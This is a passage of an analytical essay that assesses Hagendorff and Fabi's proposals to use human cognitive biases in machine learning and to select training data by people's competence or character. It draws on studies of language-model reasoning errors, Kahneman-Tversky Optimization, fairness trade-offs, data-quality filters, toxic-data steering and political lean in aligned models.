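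In this study, machine learning corrected a human-style rule. Hagendorff and Fabi hope mainly that human heuristics can improve machine learning, and one of their suggestions is to let a simple heuristic choose the features for a more complex model. Gadzinski and Castello's work on the loan data provides a test of this, because they ran six methods on all 13 variables and again on only the five that the tree had selected. With five variables, logistic regression, random forests and the neural networks lost 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points, while the other three methods gained 0.1 to 0.3. They had a fairly large training set of more than 3,500 loans, so a heuristic might help more on a smaller sample.

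### Unfair offers and gut feeling

Hagendorff and Fabi also want some machines to copy biases in social behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. A player who cares only about money should accept one dollar out of ten, but people often reject such offers. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that rejection makes evolutionary sense because it punishes unfair members of a group. The evidence comes from experiments on people. If a machine's job is to imitate a person, nobody has to show that the bias improves its judgement. For example, a machine used for negotiation practice would be a poor imitation of a person if it readily accepted one dollar. The same applies to much of the agenda in *BIASeD*, the theoretical paper by Gulati and colleagues.

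The analogy between neural networks and autism, in which the networks lack a human "gut feeling", also rests only on studies of people. In one, autistic people scored higher on a scale of effortful thinking and lower on a scale of intuitive thinking. A year after the preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi published results that count against the analogy.

### Language models that picked up human errors

Large language models learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of mostly human-written text. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They wrote 150 new puzzles so that the models couldn't just repeat published answers, and they also tested 455 people. One puzzle asks when a cave was half full of bats if the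 colony doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The correct answer is 59 days, but 30 comes to mind first.

| | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. As the models got larger, they began to give the wrong answers that the tasks were designed to elicit, and the best GPT-3 models did so more often than people. The ChatGPT models largely avoided these errors. The same pattern appeared with fifty trick questions. In one, the models were asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família "located in Madrid", when the church is in Barcelona. GPT-3-davinci-003 detected the false assumption in 18% of these questions, and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

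Part of the improvement came from working through the problem in writing. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, though only 28% of its answers were correct. But when they told ChatGPT-4 to answer without explanation, it still got 88% right. Practice may account for this, since the older model's accuracy on the doubling puzzles rose from 12% to 92% after seven solved examples. Size alone probably doesn't explain the change, because OpenAI derived ChatGPT-3.5 from GPT-3-davinci-003.

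The results show that a neural network can acquire human-like intuitive errors without anyone designing them in, and can lose them again as it becomes more capable. They don't show that human biases are useless, because the puzzles are built so that intuition fails. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the tests a "hostile" environment. They ask whether a model should perhaps overlook a small mistake in a question, as people do in conversation, or correct it to avoid spreading misinformation. This question is close to the 2022 proposal, which the article doesn't cite. In the Madrid case, a model can do both without any bias, by naming Gaudí and mentioning Barcelona.

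Later tests have had mixed results. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) found that most of the tested models' wrong answers were not the mistakes people make. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of cases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases, collecting 2.8 million responses. The models behaved as the biases predict in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reported that, by June 2026, the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic tests.

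Some biases have lasted longer than others. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, also from 2026, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models still showed signs of the availability heuristic when they judged how common certain words were. On a logic task that reveals confirmation bias in people, they did better than the human group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that biases in social judgement become stronger from one generation of models to the next. This may be compatible with the progress on puzzles, since developers can train models to find a puzzle's correct answer, but judgements about people often don't have one.

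Tests like these can't reveal a benefit because they count the biased answer as wrong. Training a model with and without a human bias in its data is more informative. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, and chose "sad" 53% of the time when the true share was half. A network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. When trained on the correct labels instead, it was 96% accurate and showed no such bias. *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (2026) likewise reports that models improved after researchers corrected the cognitive biases of the people who had labelled the data.

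Both results concern biased labels, whereas Hagendorff and Fabi propose building biases into the algorithm. A person's shortcut saves time or copes with missing information. A language model trained on human text may reproduce the shortcut's mistakes without the procedure that made it worthwhile. *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for such biases, similarly attributes models' biases to statistical patterns in their training data, and human heuristics to evolution and limited resources.

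### Loss aversion as a training method

The most prominent attempt to use a human bias in training language models is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It draws on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome relative to a reference point, care less about each additional gain or loss, and are loss-averse. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

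KTO learns from responses that people have marked simply as good or bad. For each response, the method computes *r*, the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began, and compares it with a reference point *z*₀, which reflects how far the model has moved on average. Training then tries to increase

value of a good response = *λ*_D · *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*₀))

value of a bad response = *λ*_U · *σ*(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*))

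The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the value levels off once a good response has become much more likely or a bad one much less likely. The constant *β* controls how quickly it levels off. The weights *λ*_D and *λ*_U set the importance of good and bad responses, respectively, and the method is loss-averse when *λ*_U is larger than *λ*_D.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each response, which is easier to collect than a comparison. This result is the best evidence so far that a theory of human bias can help engineers design a learning method.

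KTO supports Hagendorff and Fabi's proposal only in part. Its weights for gains and losses are equal by default, so the standard version has a reference point and levels off but isn't loss-averse. KTO also uses the bias to model what the people judging the responses would value, and doesn't aim to make the language model reason with human shortcuts. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that no single method in this family is best everywhere, and that the right choice depends on which inductive biases suit the setting.

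## Choosing training data on ethical grounds

The preprint's other proposal is to train systems only on data from the people who are "most competent or morally versed" for a task. Companies often use all the behavioural data they can collect, so their systems learn what people do on average. Hagendorff and Fabi write that most work on fairness changes the learning algorithm or corrects its output. They think developers undervalue filtering, which keeps bad examples out of training.

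Hagendorff and Fabi have a precedent in medical AI, where some projects let only experts label the images. A radiologist's label counts for more because she reads X-rays better, and nobody has to judge her character. They extend this practice from skill to character. They would favour data that show friendliness, truthfulness and concern for others, and disadvantage people whose data show impulsiveness, bad language or incorrect beliefs. The precedent supports selecting for skill, which developers can check against the task itself, but it gives much less support to selecting for virtue.

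### How to rank people

Hagendorff had already made the proposal in *Linking Human and Machine Behavior*, a 2021 article in *Minds and Machines*. An early version, *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (2020), draws on sociology and psychology to rank behaviour. Theories of social class hold that money, education and connections shape people's habits, including what they do online. Theories of moral development, such as Lawrence Kohlberg's, link higher stages of development to better behaviour. Companies can estimate personality, intelligence or mental health from digital traces such as searches, typing and profile pictures. Hagendorff would use these estimates to decide whose data a system learns from.

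A ranking also needs a better and a worse end. Hagendorff argues that psychological theories already contain the better end, which he calls an "attraction pole". On the five standard personality dimensions, he considers it better to be more open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable. He says that people hardly dispute such values, but that seems hasty, because a quiet person isn't ethically worse than a talkative one. Class is an even more doubtful guide. Hagendorff and Fabi themselves say that people largely inherit their social position and that injustice can affect it, so a filter based on class would carry that injustice into the data.

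Hagendorff answers seven objections, with mixed success. He responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that small groups of developers already build values into software that millions of people use, so they should choose those values carefully. On privacy, he concedes that the approach depends on surveillance, and he calls his own defence, that the tracking exists anyway, "a weak excuse". He adds that companies could work with anonymous, aggregated data. But a company has to link a person's traces before it can infer her character.

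### Four filters

The preprint's four ethical case studies apply the idea to familiar products. Hagendorff and Fabi name each case study after a kind of bias that data scientists normally try to remove, such as population bias. They did not test any of the filters they propose.

| Product | Signals | Data to favour | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media feeds | Speed of reactions and comments, scrolling and reading habits | Reflective use over impulsive use | Less spread of content that provokes strong emotion |
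| Online shops | Product views, purchases, reviews, search terms, personality | Health- and eco-conscious customers | Recommendations, prices and search results that encourage healthier, more sustainable shopping |
| Self-driving cars | Pedal pressure, following distance, outbursts, traits such as age and impulsivity | Safe, considerate drivers | A safer autopilot |
| Language models | Author's education, occupation and language skills, editing and peer review | Edited, professional text | Fluent language without abuse or prejudice |

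Hagendorff's 2020 version also covered search engines, which would give less weight to the clicks of people who search for extremist terms, visit poor websites or make many typing errors.

Some of these signals measure the goal better than others. Following distance is part of driving safely, but people can also read conspiracy theories slowly and carefully. The shop could rank sustainable products higher without classifying its customers. Training on data from eco-conscious customers might also teach the system to recommend products that other customers can't afford, since sustainable products tend to cost more, as Hagendorff acknowledges.

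### What a filter does to 1,000 drivers

Suppose a carmaker has recordings from 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 are risky. Its filter catches 80% of the risky drivers and wrongly drops 10% of the safe ones, so it removes 80 risky drivers and 90 safe ones. Of the 830 who remain, 20 are risky, so the risky share falls from 10% to about 2.4%. That is a large improvement for the loss of 17% of the drivers, even though more than half of those removed drive safely.

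Those 90 safe drivers may come disproportionately from one group. Hagendorff and Fabi report that drivers who cause crashes tend to be young and male, and more often have low incomes or poor mental health, and they suggest using such traits to predict risk. Suppose 100 of the 900 safe drivers are young men. A filter that relies on age and sex might drop 50 of them and only 40 of the other 800. Its overall error rate is still 10%, but a safe young man is ten times as likely to be dropped as any other safe driver.

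Hagendorff argues that classification errors would skew the data only if they were overwhelmingly common. The example shows that less common errors can also skew the data if they fall mostly on one group. The young men may lose little, since nobody denies them a job or a loan. The larger risk is to the car's performance. If the filter mostly drops data from poorer drivers, for instance, the car may learn less about the streets where they live.

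Hagendorff compares his approach with a hiring test for firefighters, an example he takes from Dutta and colleagues. The test requires candidates to lift heavy weights, which favours men, but it is acceptable because firefighters need to do that. The equivalent for drivers would be a filter based only on how they drive. It wouldn't need their age, sex or income, and it would avoid much of the problem.

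Even a perfect filter could remove useful recordings. Careful drivers have few near misses, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. The carmaker might do better to keep the risky recordings and mark the mistakes in them.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Hagendorff and Fabi defend deliberate bias partly by calling neutrality a myth. They cite a theorem about fairness, which they say proves that perfect fairness is unachievable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that estimate how likely something is to be true of a person, for example that a driver will cause a crash. They asked whether such a score can meet three conditions for two groups at once:

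- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, about 20% of the drivers with a score of 20% cause a crash, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: drivers who cause a crash have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: drivers who don't cause a crash have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or both groups have the same crash rate. A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be a group's crash rate, *x* the average score of its drivers who crash, and *y* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its crash rate:

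*p* · *x* + (1 − *p*) · *y* = *p*

Rearranging gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0).

Suppose that 20% of younger drivers and 10% of older drivers cause a crash, and that a calibrated risk score averages 60% for the crash-causing drivers in each group. The score then averages 10% for safe younger drivers and about 4.4% for safe older ones. Safe younger drivers are therefore rated more than twice as risky as safe older drivers, although they have done nothing to deserve it.

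This theorem gives no particular support to the preprint's remedy. It shows that some measures of fairness conflict, but developers can still satisfy one or two of them, so removing bias isn't pointless. Kleinberg and colleagues say they don't mean to recommend any way of handling the conflict. The theorem also applies to the remedy, because a filter that scores drivers for risk is subject to the same conflict as any other risk score.

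Hagendorff and Fabi's better argument is that neutrality can itself be a contestable value. A company that trains on everyone's clicks gives most weight to the people who click most, and that is also a choice. Developers therefore have good reason to choose their data openly and defend the choice. But the lack of a neutral dataset doesn't show that data from virtuous people are best, just as Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias but not which one.

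### Whose writing passes the filter

Language model developers were already using a filter like the preprint's on text. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from ordinary web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group when selecting training data for GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers.

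They then compared the average scores of 968 schools. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. For example, the average score was one percentage point higher where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, but they added up to large differences between rich, educated cities and poor rural areas.

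The scores were also a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. The classifier's scores for essays from an English proficiency test depended far more on the topic than on the examiners' marks. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

This classifier looked only at the words of a text, and OpenAI didn't design it to find ethical writing. Hagendorff and Fabi would also consider whether an editor or peer reviewer had checked the text, which might be a better sign of accuracy. But they also suggest using the writer's education and occupation, which would favour privileged writers more directly than OpenAI's classifier did.

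### Learning from rushed choices

The best evidence for the preprint's argument concerns social media. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers. They randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a less stressful clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the others.

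Agan and colleagues trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, then had both rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than other recommendations, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased (3.3 places, against 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices). But the men's own preference for their group was no stronger when they rushed (0.5 points, against 0.8 when they didn't), and neither figure was statistically significant. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices and can reveal a bias that is hard to detect in individual ones. This explains why the algorithms showed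 a bias, but not why rushing made it larger.

Agan and colleagues also studied 662 Facebook users in the US. The News Feed ranked posts from friends of the user's own race higher, even after the researchers accounted for how much the user wanted to see each post. They found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully than posts. They found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

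These results support choosing data from moments when people reflect, as the preprint's social media case mostly does, but not choosing data from reflective people. The same person can click thoughtlessly on a bus and carefully at home, and Agan and colleagues assigned the rush at random, so their results show the effect of rushing rather than differences between people.

Developers can also use data on impulsive behaviour without discarding them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms should infer the state of mind behind people's behaviour, not just predict the behaviour. A video site could then treat a late-night binge as weak evidence of what a viewer wants.

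### When bad data help

The preprint assumes that a system behaves better if it never learns from bad examples. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption. They trained language models with about a billion parameters on the same clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data.

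Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity, as it writes, away from the pattern associated with toxic text. Another was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The table gives toxicity scores from one of their two tests, on a scale of 0 to 100 where lower is better.

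| Treatment | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic than the model with clean data, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Li and colleagues explain that a model with more toxic examples forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, one that is easier to suppress because it overlaps less with other concepts. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering did little damage.

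The result comes from small models and one kind of bad text, and with steering, the benefit shrank once more than 10% of the data came from 4chan. It doesn't show that developers should stop filtering. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported that removing text about dangerous biology made models much harder to retrain for misuse. That filter was meant to keep knowledge out of the model. But a chatbot has to recognise insults to avoid them, so in the preprint's language case it may be better to include some bad text and teach the model what is wrong with it.

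### Whose feedback, and whose politics

Developers now shape a language model's behaviour largely after its initial training, often by having people rate its answers. In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (January 2023), Hagendorff and Fabi discuss how to choose raters for models that learn to summarise texts. They prefer a few carefully chosen raters with strong language skills to a crowd of online workers. Raters would have to pass at least ten practice trials, and researchers would discard the data of anyone whose ratings differed too much from those of experts.

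This approach continues the preprint's idea of learning from the most competent people, but it selects them by how well they do the task, not by their personality or moral development. Hagendorff and Fabi also warn that a pool of mostly young raters may neglect what matters to older people, and they want raters to guard against their own cognitive biases, such as remembering best what they read first or last. Even the expert standard is uncertain, since researchers in two earlier projects they cite agreed with one another about summaries in only 60% and 73% of cases.

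Hagendorff has since applied the argument about neutrality to politics. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), he claims that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because fairness, harm avoidance and respect for scientific evidence fit progressive values better. He calls neutrality "neither feasible nor desirable" and objects to researchers who treat the lean as a defect.

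Other studies support the observation that models lean left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, and found that models, especially larger ones, favoured left-leaning parties. The cause is less clear. Hagendorff attributes the lean mainly to training that takes place after the initial stage. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also found that every model it covered leaned left, but attributes this to the text that models learn from.

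The claim that the lean is inevitable is weaker. Honesty requires a model to contradict people who deny climate change, whichever party they support, but it doesn't determine how high taxes should be. Hagendorff also grants that conservatives may give more weight to loyalty, authority and tradition, and that developers leave these values out. If developers could have included them, the lean comes from a particular idea of good behaviour rather than from alignment itself.

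His evidence also complicates the earlier proposal. He cites studies in which people on the left score higher on average for openness and reflective thinking, two of the traits that his 2020 ranking and the preprint's social media filter would favor. If those averages are right, a filter for good character would also remove more conservatives than progressives from the data, even without information about how they vote.
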